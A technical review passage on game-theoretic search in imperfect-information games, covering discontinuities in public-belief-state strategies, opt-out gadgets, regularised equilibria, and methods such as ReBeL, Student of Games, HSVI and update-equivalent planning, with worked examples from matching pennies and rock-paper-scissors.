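The second mover's value is continuous at ½ but has a kink there. The best reply flips at that point from always heads to always tails. The values of the first mover's two situations flip too, because they are slopes of the value function, and a slope jumps at a kink. Sokota and colleagues use this game to prove that an equilibrium strategy need not vary continuously with the public belief state.

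### Why values are continuous and strategies are not

The value of a public belief state, in contrast, is always continuous, as Sokota and colleagues also prove. If both players' strategies are fixed and no payoff is larger than M in either direction, then replacing the distribution b over histories with b′ changes the expected payoff by at most

M · Σ |b(h) − b′(h)|, summed over all histories h.

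This limit is the same for every pair of strategies, so it also applies to the value when both players play optimally. In matching pennies, M is 1. Moving p from 0.501 to 0.511 changes each of the two probabilities by 0.01, so the value can change by at most 0.02, and it changes by exactly that much, from 0.002 to 0.022. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) proves a similar result for partially observable stochastic games, a more general model of games with hidden information. Continuity is useful there because the solution methods compute values only at a sample of belief states.

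For strategies, the general result is the maximum theorem. Suppose a payoff varies continuously with a parameter and with a choice from a closed and bounded set. Then the best achievable payoff varies continuously with the parameter. Also, if a sequence of best choices approaches a limit as the parameter approaches some value, that limit is a best choice at that value. For example, always heads and always tails must both be best replies at p = ½, since each is the best reply on one side of ½. A strategy can therefore jump only where several choices are tied for best. If the best choice is always unique, it varies continuously.

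Such ties are common in equilibrium. In matching pennies, the first mover picks heads half the time because any other probability would give the second mover a single best reply. As a solver approaches the equilibrium, it also approaches the point where the second mover's best reply flips.

### Opt-out values in Coin Toss

Sokota and colleagues write that in opt-out methods, "the policy and value are discontinuous functions of the opt-out values". They give no example, but Coin Toss is a small enough game to check this claim in.

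Leaving out forfeits, suppose that when Player 1 plays on instead of selling the coin, Player 2 guesses heads with probability h and tails otherwise. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2h to Player 1 with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. With opt-out values t_H and t_T, both between −1 and 1, Player 1's payoff in the re-solving gadget is

½ · max(t_H, 1 − 2h) + ½ · max(t_T, 2h − 1).

To keep Player 1 from gaining by entering with heads, h must be at least (1 − t_H)/2. To keep Player 1 from gaining by entering with tails, h must be at most (1 + t_T)/2. Both conditions can hold only if t_H + t_T is at least zero.

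Player 1 should enter equally often with either coin, because Player 2 would otherwise guess the more likely side. Always entering then earns zero on average, and always opting out earns (t_H + t_T)/2. This gives three cases:

- If t_H + t_T is positive, Player 1 always opts out. Player 2 can choose any h from (1 − t_H)/2 to (1 + t_T)/2.
- If t_H + t_T is negative, Player 1 always enters. Player 2 can again choose any h between the same two numbers, but their order is reversed.
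- If t_H + t_T is zero, Player 1 can enter with any probability, as long as it is the same for both coins. The two numbers coincide, so Player 2 has only one solution.

The true equilibrium values are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero and give h = ¼. If the estimate for tails is −0.49 instead, Player 1 never enters and h can be anything from 0.25 to 0.255. If it is −0.51, Player 1 always enters and h can be anything from 0.245 to 0.25. Between these two estimates, Player 1's probability of entering jumps from 0 to 1, but Player 2's strategy moves by at most 0.01. Whichever solution Player 2 uses, Player 1 can win at most 0.005 in the real game.

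Only the opponent's choice in the gadget jumps. The value of the gadget game, max(0, (t_H + t_T)/2), is continuous. The searching player's strategy is not unique, but the interval of solutions moves and shrinks smoothly.

The same is true in every finite gadget game. The searching player's problem is a linear program in which the opt-out values appear only as limits in the constraints. Its set of solutions varies continuously with those limits if the strategy is written as probabilities of whole sequences of the player's own actions. The opponent's strategy solves the dual program, where the opt-out values are coefficients of the objective, and those solutions can jump. The criticism therefore holds for the opponent's strategy and the range it implies, but not for the value of the gadget game or the searching player's set of solutions.

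The jump remains even when the estimates are accurate. If the opt-out values are exactly right and equilibrium play reaches the subgame, the opponent gets the same amount by opting out as by entering with the equilibrium range. Raising all the opt-out values slightly makes the opponent opt out, and lowering them slightly makes the opponent enter. Good estimates therefore put the gadget close to the point where the opponent's choice flips, although they limit how far the searching player's strategy can go wrong.

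CFR weights the searching player's values by the probability that the opponent enters the subgame. Once the opponent stops entering, those values are zero and CFR no longer adjusts the strategy, so the solution it returns depends on its earlier iterations. Programs such as DeepStack also pass the opponent's range to a value network, so a jump in that range changes the network's inputs. Student of Games halves such a jump by mixing the gadget's range equally with the range from the previous search. Schmid and colleagues report that this improves performance in practice.

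Whether h jumps also depends on the gadget. In Coin Toss, the max-margin gadget always gives the midpoint of the interval, h = (2 − t_H + t_T)/4, and Player 1 starts with heads and tails equally often whatever the opt-out values are. Neither quantity jumps, although the opponent's choice of starting situation can jump in games with more than two. The refined gadget of Kubíček and colleagues gives one end of the interval or the other, so h jumps as the gadget's prior passes even odds. If the opt-out values come from the blueprint, both ends are safe, so the jump cannot make the program more exploitable than its blueprint.

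### What a value network can learn

DeepStack and ReBeL need the values of individual hands, which do jump. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can't reproduce a jump exactly. In matching pennies, the correct values for heads and tails are 1 and −1 just below p = ½ and −1 and 1 just above it. Any continuous network's total error over the two values must therefore approach 2 or more as p approaches ½ from at least one side.

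DeepStack's error bound assumes that the network is close to exact equilibrium values everywhere, but a large error need not do any harm. Schmid and colleagues consider a first mover who picks heads with probability 0.501 and a network that outputs zero for both heads and tails. The exact values are −1 and 1, so the network's total error is 2, which makes the bound useless because nobody can lose more than one point a game. Yet zero is exactly what each choice is worth against a second mover who picks heads or tails with equal probability, and that reply earns the second mover only 0.002 less than the best reply.

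They therefore split the error into two parts. The first, ε, is how much the players could gain by improving some pair of strategies for the subgame. The second, ξ, is how far the network's output is from the values of those strategies. In the example, ε is 0.002 and ξ is zero. The sum ε + cξ, for any constant c, varies continuously with the ranges, so it may be a better learning target than the exact values. The exploitability bound for Student of Games uses ε + ξ as the network's error, so it remains informative near a jump. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes certain approximate value functions continuous.

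If the second mover's probability of heads falls linearly from 1 at p = 0.45 to 0 at p = 0.55, the first mover's values change continuously. The second mover loses at most 0.025 compared with a best response, at p = 0.475 and p = 0.525. Halving the width of the transition would halve this maximum loss but make the values change twice as fast, so the network would have to learn a steeper function.

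The location of the transition matters more than its shape. When the midpoint is at 0.5, heads and tails are worth the same to the first mover only at p = 0.5, so a search that settles where they are equal finds the equilibrium. If the network's midpoint were at 0.52, the search would settle there instead, and the second mover could win 0.04 points a game. A training loss that averages errors over many ranges does not directly measure how far the midpoint is from 0.5.

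### Several correct values for one state

At a tie, a network may be trained on different correct values for the same input. If half of the training examples come from one optimal value function and half from another, the network will tend to learn their average. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) raises the question of whether that average is always optimal too, but does not answer it.

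This is consistent with the result that ReBeL can safely average supergradients, because Kovařík and colleagues impose a stricter requirement. The values must belong to a pair of strategies that is also optimal in situations a player could reach only by changing their own earlier play. They prove that averaging two such pairs of strategies can produce a pair that does not meet this requirement. Their proof does not settle whether the average values can meet it, because some other pair might still have those values.

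One of their examples shows why the requirement about unreached situations matters. Two players first play matching pennies, and player 1 wins if the choices match. A match on heads pays very slightly more than one point. Player 1 then chooses either to do nothing or to give the opponent 1,000 points. Doing nothing is obviously right. But a value function could assume that player 1 will give the points away after any first move that player 1's current strategy never makes. It would still be correct for all play that actually occurs, so it would give every pair of first-round strategies its correct overall value.

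CFR nevertheless fails when it uses this function:

1. It starts with both players choosing heads and tails equally often. Nothing is unreached, so all the values are correct.
2. Heads is slightly better for player 1 because of the higher payoff, and tails is slightly better for player 2. Both players switch completely.
3. Player 1 now loses a point every time and should change to tails. But player 1 never plays tails, so the value function assumes the gift would follow and gives tails a value of −999. Player 1 stays with heads, and the solver never recovers.

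Here the value of tails drops by 1,000 points when its probability reaches zero, and this jump ruins the solution. Kovařík and colleagues prove that CFR does converge if the values are optimal wherever a player could go by changing only their own play. They think ReBeL's values probably meet this condition. Solving the subgames with CFR produces such values, provided the solver keeps the two players' ranges separate and so does not discard unreached hands. The example is therefore a warning about how to generate training data, but it does not show that DeepStack or ReBeL fails in this way.

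Sokota and colleagues also object that a program has to estimate opt-out values separately from self-play. The objection is fair for programs that take these values from a blueprint, but less so for Student of Games, which uses the opponent's average values from its previous search. However, Student of Games uses the gadget in its practice games, where the opponent's range is part of the solution, while most of its value targets come from subgames with both ranges fixed. The mismatch in ranges that Brown and colleagues pointed out can therefore still arise.

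### Searching again and searching longer

The most limiting restrictions in practice, among those Sokota and colleagues list for ReBeL, are the bans on searching again within a subgame and on changing the number of iterations. Matching pennies shows how these bans relate to the jump. Suppose one search computes the first mover's strategy and a second search computes a best reply to it. More iterations in the first search might improve p from 0.501 to 0.4999, but the reply then flips from always tails to always heads. With still more iterations, p gets closer to ½, but the reply may keep flipping without approaching the even mixture, which is the second mover's only safe strategy.

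ReBeL's restrictions make such flips balance out across its random draws. These restrictions are a real drawback, and better hardware or a more accurate network would not remove them.

Opt-out values avoid the problem. In matching pennies, if the second mover's search must give the first mover an expected payoff of no more than zero for both heads and tails, the even mixture is the only solution, whatever the first mover's estimated range. The exploitability bound that Schmid and colleagues prove for repeated searches doesn't require the opponent's gadget choice to be continuous.

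Extra search time also helps. Schmid and colleagues trained Student of Games with 100 tree expansions per search in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map, then tested the same networks with different amounts of search. They ran the program at every public state, so that each search built on the ones before it, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. Exploitability fell as training progressed, and fell further when the program searched longer than in training. These games are small, but the test directly measures the ability to improve with more search than in training, which ReBeL's guarantee rules out.

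### How much harm the jumps do

None of these works measures how much the jumps increase exploitability or reduce playing strength. Sokota and colleagues tested a solver on versions of the doubled rock-paper-scissors game and Kuhn poker in which players announce their strategies. Without regularisation, its strategies remained highly exploitable in the original games. But the solver used neither opt-out values nor random iterations, so the experiment shows why such safeguards are necessary, but not how much the remaining jumps matter in a program that has them. Sokota and colleagues leave a comparison of a full-scale regularised program with ReBeL and Student of Games to future work.

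The closest evidence comes from Kovařík and colleagues, who trained value networks for Leduc hold'em and two bidding games, five-card Goofspiel and oshi-zumo. They assigned random strategies to the early part of each game and solved the rest with 1,000 iterations of a CFR variant. They then ran depth-limited CFR with networks saved at different stages of training and computed the exploitability of the early-game strategies it found. Exploitability fell along with the network's error and eventually dropped below 0.01, about as low as when they solved the whole game. With a network that always returned the same value, exploitability was between 0.2 and 0.7.

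Kovařík and colleagues report no practical difficulty from the lack of unique values. Exploitability became low long before the network's error reached its minimum, so the remaining errors added little exploitability. The networks also worked well on ranges quite unlike the random ones used in training. However, the researchers' largest game has about 5,000 information sets, and they did not separate errors near jumps from other errors.

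DeepStack and Libratus beat professional poker players, and Obscuro beat the top-ranked Fog of War chess player, so programs can play very well despite the jumps. But these matches don't show whether the programs would have been stronger or harder to exploit without the jumps, since nobody played such a version. The best-supported objections to the jumps are that they restrict how a program can search, as in ReBeL, and that they make an error bound uninformative, as in DeepStack. There is much less evidence that they weaken play.

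The following table compares the methods. "Entry choice" means the opponent's decision to enter the subgame or opt out.

| Method | Added mechanism | Main inputs to a search | Main restrictions | What can jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe solving | None | Both players' ranges | No protection if the opponent leaves the blueprint | The strategy, when a range changes |
| Libratus | Opt-out values from the blueprint, after an unsafe first search | Own range and opt-out values; both ranges in the first search | Needs a detailed blueprint and solves to the end of the hand | The entry choice; the strategy in the first search |
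| DeepStack | Opt-out values from the previous search | Own range and the opponent's values | Must list every private hand; trains its networks round by round | The entry choice; the hand values its networks learn |
| Student of Games | The same, with a tree that grows during the search | Own range and the opponent's values, from the nearest state already searched | Must list every private situation | The entry choice; exact hand values, though its error measure allows continuous approximations |
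| ReBeL | Plays the strategy of a randomly drawn solver iteration | Both players' ranges, as implied by that iteration | Low-regret solver, same search settings as in training, no new search within a subgame | The strategy and the hand values, when a range changes |
| Obscuro | Opt-out values from Stockfish and the previous search | A sample of possible positions and the previous search tree | No general guarantee | The entry choice; the move played, when it uses only the most probable one |

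## Regularised equilibria: planning without discontinuities

A strategy can jump only where several choices are tied for best. Sokota and colleagues avoid the jumps by changing the payoffs slightly, so that every subgame has exactly one equilibrium. A program can then solve each public belief state much as a chess program solves a position, without opt-out values or random iterations. However, the equilibrium it finds is for a slightly different game.

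### The public belief game

The card game with a referee is an example of what Sokota and colleagues call a *public belief game*. Every two-player zero-sum game has a public belief version. In this version, the states are public belief states, and a move is a *decision rule*, which gives the probability of each action in every private situation the player could be in. Payoffs are averages over those situations.

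*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes this as two coordinators playing a perfect-information game. A solution specifies what each coordinator announces in any state. To use it in the original game, a player assumes that both sides have followed the solution so far, looks up the decision rule for the resulting beliefs, and draws an action from that rule for the hand they hold.

This translation can fail completely. Sokota and colleagues prove it with a rigged version of matching pennies:

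1. Red secretly decides whether the game will be fair or rigged.
2. Blue, who doesn't know which it is, picks heads, picks tails or opts out. Opting out ends the game with no payoff to either player.
3. If Blue stays in, Red picks heads or tails without seeing Blue's choice. In a rigged game, Red wins a point whatever the choices are. In a fair game, Blue wins a point if they match and Red wins one if they differ.

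Blue's only equilibrium strategy in the original game is to always opt out. If Blue stayed in with any positive probability, Red could profit by rigging every game. The value of the game is therefore zero.

The public belief game has an equilibrium that looks quite different, in which Red announces that the game is certain to be fair. Blue then stays in and announces heads and tails with equal probability, and Red finally announces heads. (The proof has tails in one place, but the strategy it defines picks heads.) The average payoff is zero, and neither player can improve on it. If Red announced any chance of rigging, Blue would opt out. If Blue favored one side of the coin, Red would hear this and pick the other.

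In the original game, Blue's strategy in this solution is to stay in every time and mix evenly, which loses a point every game if Red always rigs. Red's strategy is to play fair and always pick heads, which loses a point every game if Blue always picks heads. Neither player can lose more than a point per game, so both strategies are as exploitable as possible.

Red also has an equilibrium strategy in the original game that always plays fair and then mixes evenly, so announcing a fair game is not itself a mistake. The problem is that once Blue knows the game is fair, opting out and mixing evenly are both worth zero, so the public belief game gives Blue no reason to prefer the reply that is safe when Red makes no announcement.

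### A penalty that leaves one equilibrium

The remedy is to charge each player for moving away from a fixed reference strategy, the magnet. If π is a player's mixture at some decision and ρ is the magnet's, the charge is α · KL(π, ρ), where

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/ρ(a)), summed over the actions a.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixtures are equal and grows as they move apart. The weight α scales the penalty. Each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff, so the game remains zero-sum. If the magnet assigns equal probability to all actions, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness.

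In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) used this penalty for another purpose, to make learning converge. They studied a family of learning methods whose strategies can circle a mixed equilibrium indefinitely. With the penalty, the strategy itself converges, so there is no need to average over iterations. They also proved that the penalized game has only one equilibrium as long as α is positive and the magnet gives every action some probability.

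Giving an action zero probability is never optimal, because a small enough probability reduces the penalty by more than it can reduce the payoff. Both players' equilibrium strategies therefore use every action, so every situation can arise and each player has a single best reply. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best reply to any equilibrium strategy of the other. A player therefore can't have two different equilibrium strategies, because both would be best replies to the same opposing strategy.

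In the regularised equilibrium of rigged matching pennies with an even magnet and α = 0.1, Blue opts out about 99% of the time. Red rigs slightly more than half of the games and mixes evenly between heads and tails. Red's strategy can't be beaten, and a Red who always rigs wins only about 0.01 points a game from Blue.

### Why uniqueness makes the translation work

Sokota and colleagues prove that if every subgame has a unique equilibrium under the chosen penalty, the equilibrium of the public belief game translates into the equilibrium of the original game under the same penalty. Two facts in the proof hold even without a penalty.

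The opening announcement is always part of some equilibrium strategy in the original game. An equilibrium strategy is already safe against an opponent who knows it, so players lose nothing by having to announce it, and both games have the same value. An opening announcement that achieves this value must therefore have a continuation that achieves it in the original game. In the doubled rock-paper-scissors game, for example, the first mover has to announce probabilities of 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors.

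If the players follow an equilibrium of the original game up to some public state, the rest of that equilibrium is an equilibrium of the subgame they have reached. Otherwise one of them could do better in the whole game by switching to a different continuation there.

Without a penalty, the subgame may have other equilibria, and the solver may return one of those. When the penalty makes the equilibrium unique, the solver can only return the continuation of the original game's equilibrium. The proof then proceeds by induction forward through the game. The first announcement is correct, so the beliefs after it are correct. The next announcement is the opening move of the new subgame, so it is also correct, and so on to the end of the game.

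The result also holds for games between two teams, because earlier work showed how to convert these into two-player games by having teammates announce their strategies to each other.

### How continuity depends on α

If the penalty is continuous, uniqueness also makes the strategy a continuous function of the public belief state. This follows from the maximum theorem, because there are no ties at which the best choice could switch.

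In ordinary matching pennies, the second mover wins by choosing the opposite side, and the best reply flips when the first mover's probability of heads, p, passes ½. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the second mover instead plays heads with probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(1 − 2p)/α)).

At α = 0.1, moving p from 0.49 to 0.51 changes q from about 0.60 to 0.40, not from 1 to 0. The first mover's values also change smoothly. Ignoring the bonuses, which are the same for both sides of the coin, holding heads is worth 2q − 1, so its value goes from about 0.20 to −0.20 instead of from 1 to −1. A value network can learn such a function, and only one function is correct.

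The slope of q at p = ½ is −1/α, so continuity helps less as α shrinks. At α = 0.01, the same change in p moves q from 0.98 to 0.02, which is effectively still a jump.

A large α moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game. Sokota and colleagues prove that the exploitability of a regularised equilibrium is at most

αT|log ε|,

where T is the number of moves in the game and ε is the smallest probability that the magnet gives to any action. The penalty at one decision can't exceed α|log ε|, so over a whole game it can't distort the payoffs by more than T times that amount.

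The table shows both effects. The regularised equilibria are for the doubled rock-paper-scissors game, where T is 2 and an even magnet makes ε equal to 1/3. The last column gives the slope in matching pennies.

| α | Rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | Bound | Slope of q at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427, 0.306, 0.267 | 0.23 | 2.2 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.413, 0.386, 0.201 | 0.017 | 0.22 | −10 |
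| 0.01 | 0.401, 0.399, 0.200 | 0.0014 | 0.022 | −100 |

The bound is 10 to 15 times too high here, but a designer who wanted a guarantee would have to use it. In a game with ten moves and four actions per move, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 requires an α of about 0.0007. With that α, the second mover's probability of heads in matching pennies would fall from 94% to 6% as p rose from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

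Perolat and colleagues' method converges to an exact equilibrium of the original game without shrinking α. It solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new magnet, and repeats. In doubled rock-paper-scissors with α = 0.1, changing the magnet once lowers exploitability from 0.017 to about 0.004.

Replacing the magnet repeatedly does not avoid the trade-off if the program does it inside a subgame with fixed beliefs. In matching pennies, each new magnet multiplies the odds of heads by the same factor, so after k rounds the slope is −k/α, the same as if the program had divided α by k. Any method that approaches the exact best reply must also approach its discontinuity.

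### Rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker

Sokota and colleagues tested the public belief versions of doubled rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker with exact values instead of neural networks. Their solver was magnetic mirror descent, an update rule that builds in the penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, they computed the second mover's reply by formula and used the solver only for the first mover. In Kuhn poker, they computed the last decision by formula. At each iteration they updated the first decision once and recomputed the second, using more updates as the run went on.

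The rock-paper-scissors experiments compared no regularisation, a fixed α, and an α that shrank during the run (called annealing).

| Regularisation | Exploitability in the public belief game | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls towards zero | Stays high |
| Fixed | Settles above zero | Settles above zero, at a lower level than with none |
| Annealed | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

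In Kuhn poker, the strategies behaved the same way in the original game. Sokota and colleagues did not report exploitability in the public belief version because it is hard to compute exactly.

The first row is the clearest evidence for their diagnosis. The success of annealing is harder to generalize from. *NashDreamer* (2026), which describes a learning method for zero-sum games with hidden information, notes that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet does not converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Its authors know of no convergence proof for annealing or for changing the magnet.

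*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* objects more broadly that regularised solutions may be highly exploitable in the original game and are not guaranteed to be exact equilibria. It is right about exactness, and regularised solutions may indeed be highly exploitable when α is large, but the bound rules this out when α is small enough. No one has yet proved that a practical solver can reliably reach such a small α.

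Sokota and colleagues expect this to be manageable. In other experiments with the same solver, annealing was competitive with CFR in games small enough for the solver to store a full strategy. In larger games with neural networks, substantial regularisation still gave good results on approximate measures of exploitability. A program may therefore not need a very small α if network error is the bigger problem.

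### ReBeL without its restrictions

For larger games, Sokota and colleagues propose a program that would look almost the same as ReBeL, except that both the search and the value network would use the penalized payoffs. During play, it would proceed as follows:

1. It starts from beliefs computed from its own strategies for both players.
2. It solves the subgame approximately, with any suitable solver.
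3. It plays the resulting strategy for one move and updates the beliefs.
4. It searches again at the next decision.

Searching again within a subgame is safe here, unlike in ReBeL, because the new search has the same unique solution as the old one. The program can also search for longer in play than in training, since more iterations only bring it closer to that solution. For the same reason, it doesn't need a low-regret solver. It also doesn't have to estimate opt-out values.

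These advantages depend on accurate solutions, and the doubled game shows how accurate they may have to be. At α = 0.1, the first mover's regularised strategy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.413, 0.386 and 0.201. The second mover's unique reply is the same mixture, which is exploitable for only 0.017. Suppose the first search instead returned 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which is the exact equilibrium of the original game and differs from the regularised one by less than 0.015 in each probability. Rock, paper and scissors would then all earn the second mover zero, so the entropy bonus alone would determine the reply, which is to play each a third of the time. That reply loses a third of a point on average to a first mover who always plays rock.

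The penalty must therefore also be added to the earlier search, and a small error there can do a lot of damage. A smaller α makes this worse, because the gap between the two equilibria shrinks roughly in proportion to α. At α = 0.01, an error of about 0.0014 is enough to produce the same uniform reply. Continuity guarantees that sufficiently small errors have small effects, but the correspondence theorem concerns exact solutions and doesn't specify how small the errors must be.

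Like ReBeL, the proposal also requires tracking a public belief state. Sokota and colleagues list approximating these states in large games as an open problem, so regularisation alone would not make the method practical for Fog of War chess.

### An equilibrium without regularisation

*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) avoids a bad translation without relying on uniqueness. It keeps the original payoffs and stores complete strategies along with the values they guarantee. Its method is a form of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the value of a game.

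The program repeatedly plays through the game, with each player choosing optimistically according to the current bounds. It then works backwards, solving a linear program at each step to find the best mixture of stored strategies for the rest of the game. It stores this mixture with a bound on what the opponent can get against it. When the two bounds at the start of the game are within ε of each other, the stored strategies behind them form an equilibrium up to an error of ε. Delage and colleagues prove that the bounds come this close after finitely many steps.

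In matching pennies, the program may store "always heads" after visiting one set of beliefs and "always tails" after visiting another. Neither is safe alone, but the linear program at the start of the game can mix them equally. ReBeL's random draws balance its replies in a similar way. Unlike ReBeL, the program computes the weights, checks the result against its bounds, and never has to assemble a strategy from separate subgame solutions.

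The method only needs the value to be continuous, which it is even without regularisation. Continuity lets the program extend each bound to nearby beliefs it hasn't visited. But the number of beliefs it must cover grows extremely fast with the length of the game.

Delage and colleagues ran each method for up to an hour on five small benchmark games. In a six-step version of matching pennies, with one payoff doubled so that an even mixture was no longer optimal, their program needed eight minutes to get within 1% of an equilibrium. A fast variant of CFR took one minute, and linear programming on the whole game took two seconds. Their program did better only in some longer games where the other two returned nothing within the hour. In a five-step robot game, for instance, it reached a gap of 10.7%.

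The program also computes its whole strategy before play begins, so it does not plan during play. Delage and colleagues suggest that it could replace CFR as the solver inside continual re-solving, but they did not try this.

Later work has reduced the computation needed to cover so many beliefs. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) keeps a single current strategy for each player and evaluates it against a best-responding opponent. It improves the strategy only along the lines of play that the two strategies produce, with some exploration, and averages each improvement into the old strategy. On benchmark games, the method was competitive with HSVI and CFR over short horizons and often reached low exploitability faster over longer ones. Its convergence proof assumes exact local solutions and enough exploration.

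### The missing large-scale test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full-scale comparison with ReBeL and Student of Games that Sokota and colleagues left to future work. The 2024 program *RL-CFR*, the clearest successor to ReBeL in no-limit hold'em, chooses bet sizes differently but still uses CFR and the random choice of an iteration.

The closest work so far is the test-time training method that Kubicek and colleagues published in August 2026. It solves subgames with a penalty for moving away from a fixed magnet, and it runs in games too large for tables, including a large version of Battleship. However, its magnet is the blueprint, and it plays sampled games to the end instead of stopping at a learned value for a public belief state. Kubicek and colleagues left out such value functions so that errors in them wouldn't obscure the effect of the extra training. Their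 results provide evidence about regularised search in large games, but they don't test whether a regularised ReBeL would play better than the original.

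## Ataraxos and test-time training: planning by policy updates

A regularised ReBeL would still have to track a public belief state, which is infeasible in Stratego. Two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board, and a piece's type stays hidden until it takes part in a battle. Each player has over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. Ataraxos was the first program to beat top human players at Stratego. Before each move, it takes one more step of the kind of learning that trained it, for the current decision only, rather than solving a subgame.

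### Search as one more step of learning

A program that learns by self-play produces a sequence of strategies, computing each one from the one before. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* calls a search method *update equivalent* to a learning algorithm if, for any blueprint and any information set, the search plays each action with the probability that the learning algorithm would give it after one step from that blueprint. The learning algorithm's latest strategy must improve as it runs, which rules out CFR because only its average strategy converges.

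No program could carry out such a step at every information set of a large game during play. But many learning algorithms compute the new probabilities at an information set from just two things. One is the old probabilities there. The other is the *action values*, the average results of each action when both players otherwise follow the old strategy. A program can estimate these for a single information set:

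1. It draws a history that fits everything the player has seen, with the probability that history would have if both players followed the blueprint.
2. For each legal action, it takes the action in that history and plays the game out, using the blueprint for both players.
3. It repeats this until time runs out and averages the results for each action.
4. It applies the learning algorithm's update rule to the averages and the blueprint's probabilities, then draws its action from the resulting mixture.

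As the number of samples grows, the mixture approaches what the learning algorithm would have played, provided the update rule is continuous. The program's play is consistent across information sets because its choices all belong to the same next strategy. The amount of computation also doesn't grow with the number of situations in the public state, because the program improves its play only in its current situation.

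However, the program learns nothing about longer plans. It plays out each game with the old strategy, so it will overlook a move that works only with an unusual follow-up. Like unsafe solving, the search also assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint. A limit on how far the new mixture can move from the old one protects the program.

### The size of the step

The oldest search of this kind has no such limit. Monte Carlo search, which dates from 1996, simply plays the action with the highest average, and this is equivalent to one step of an algorithm called policy iteration. It works in games of perfect information. With hidden information, always picking the best action brings back the jumps at ties. (The convergence result above doesn't cover ties, since the greedy rule isn't continuous there.)

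For adversarial games, *The Update-Equivalence Framework* uses magnetic mirror descent, the solver from the experiments with regularised rock-paper-scissors. The new mixture π maximizes

Σ π(a) · q(a) − (1/λ) · KL(π, π₀) − α · KL(π, ρ),

where q(a) is the value of action a, π₀ is the blueprint's mixture, ρ is the magnet and λ is the step size. The middle term penalizes leaving the blueprint and the last term penalizes leaving the magnet. The solution has a simple form:

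π(a) is proportional to [π₀(a) · exp(λ q(a)) · ρ(a)^(αλ)]^(1/(1 + αλ)).

If the blueprint in the doubled rock-paper-scissors game has the first mover play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second mover's expected payoffs are 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 for rock, 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 for paper, and 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.4 for scissors. If the second mover's blueprint and magnet are both uniform, with α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the new probabilities are proportional to exp(0.1/1.1), exp(0.1/1.1) and exp(−0.4/1.1), or 1.095, 1.095 and 0.695. Dividing by their sum gives 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24.

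The following table repeats the calculation for other step sizes. The last column gives how much the second mover loses to a first mover who knows the new mixture.

| Step size λ | Rock, paper, scissors | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blueprint) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.49 |

A moderate step brings the second mover close to the equilibrium mixture of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but a large one overshoots it and leaves the second mover worse off than before. The greedy rule would do worse still, since it could always pick rock or always pick paper.

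A small step also smooths the jump in matching pennies. If the second mover starts from an even mixture, with an even magnet, the slope of their probability of heads is −λ/(1 + αλ) at the point where the best reply flips. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the slope is about −0.9. The regularised equilibrium with the same α has a slope of −10, which the single step approaches only as λ grows very large.

The step size also matters across information sets. In the matching game that made knowledge-limited search fail, the searching player picks heads 52% of the time for each of 100 numbers, and each separate search is aimed at correcting the whole error. If the blueprint has the opponent always pick heads and the update omits the magnet, a step of size 0.04 lowers the probability of heads to exactly 50% for every number, which is the correct frequency. A step of size 1 lowers it to 13%, so an opponent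 who switches to tails wins about 0.74 points a game.

### What has a proof

*The Update-Equivalence Framework* proves that in cooperative games, where all players receive the same payoff, a small enough update never lowers the average payoff, and raises it unless the strategy stays the same. This holds if the blueprint gives every action some probability and every player updates at every decision. The method needs no magnet in these games. The average payoff varies smoothly because it is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and each update moves the strategy in a direction that increases it, so a small enough step can't overshoot.

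The theorem doesn't specify how short the step must be, and it assumes exact action values, but the method works well in practice. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, it matched the best score achieved by search over public belief states, 24.62 out of 25, and took two seconds per move instead of 180.

There is no such theorem for adversarial games. Each player's uphill direction depends on what the other is doing, so even small steps can go in circles, as mirror descent does in rock-paper-scissors. The magnet damps these cycles, and in many experiments the strategy stabilized. The argument for using the method in search is that if magnetic mirror descent reliably approaches an equilibrium, a search that reproduces one of its steps should improve the blueprint on average.

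Even if the premise holds, a sequence of strategies can approach an equilibrium even when some steps raise exploitability. According to Kubicek and colleagues, newer work has proved that regularised policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, converge even when they store a separate mixture for each information set. This result also concerns many steps over the whole game, not one step taken during play.

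The other evidence comes from small games, including Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and four-sided liar's dice. The researchers tested three extensions of the basic search by repeating the corresponding updates over the whole game. The first also updated the player's own later decisions, the second computed beliefs from the new strategy instead of the blueprint, and the third also updated the opponent's next decision. All three converged to a regularised equilibrium, and gradually weakening the penalty could make them approach an exact one. This suggests that designers have some freedom in building such a search, as long as each local update uses the damped rule.

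### Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe

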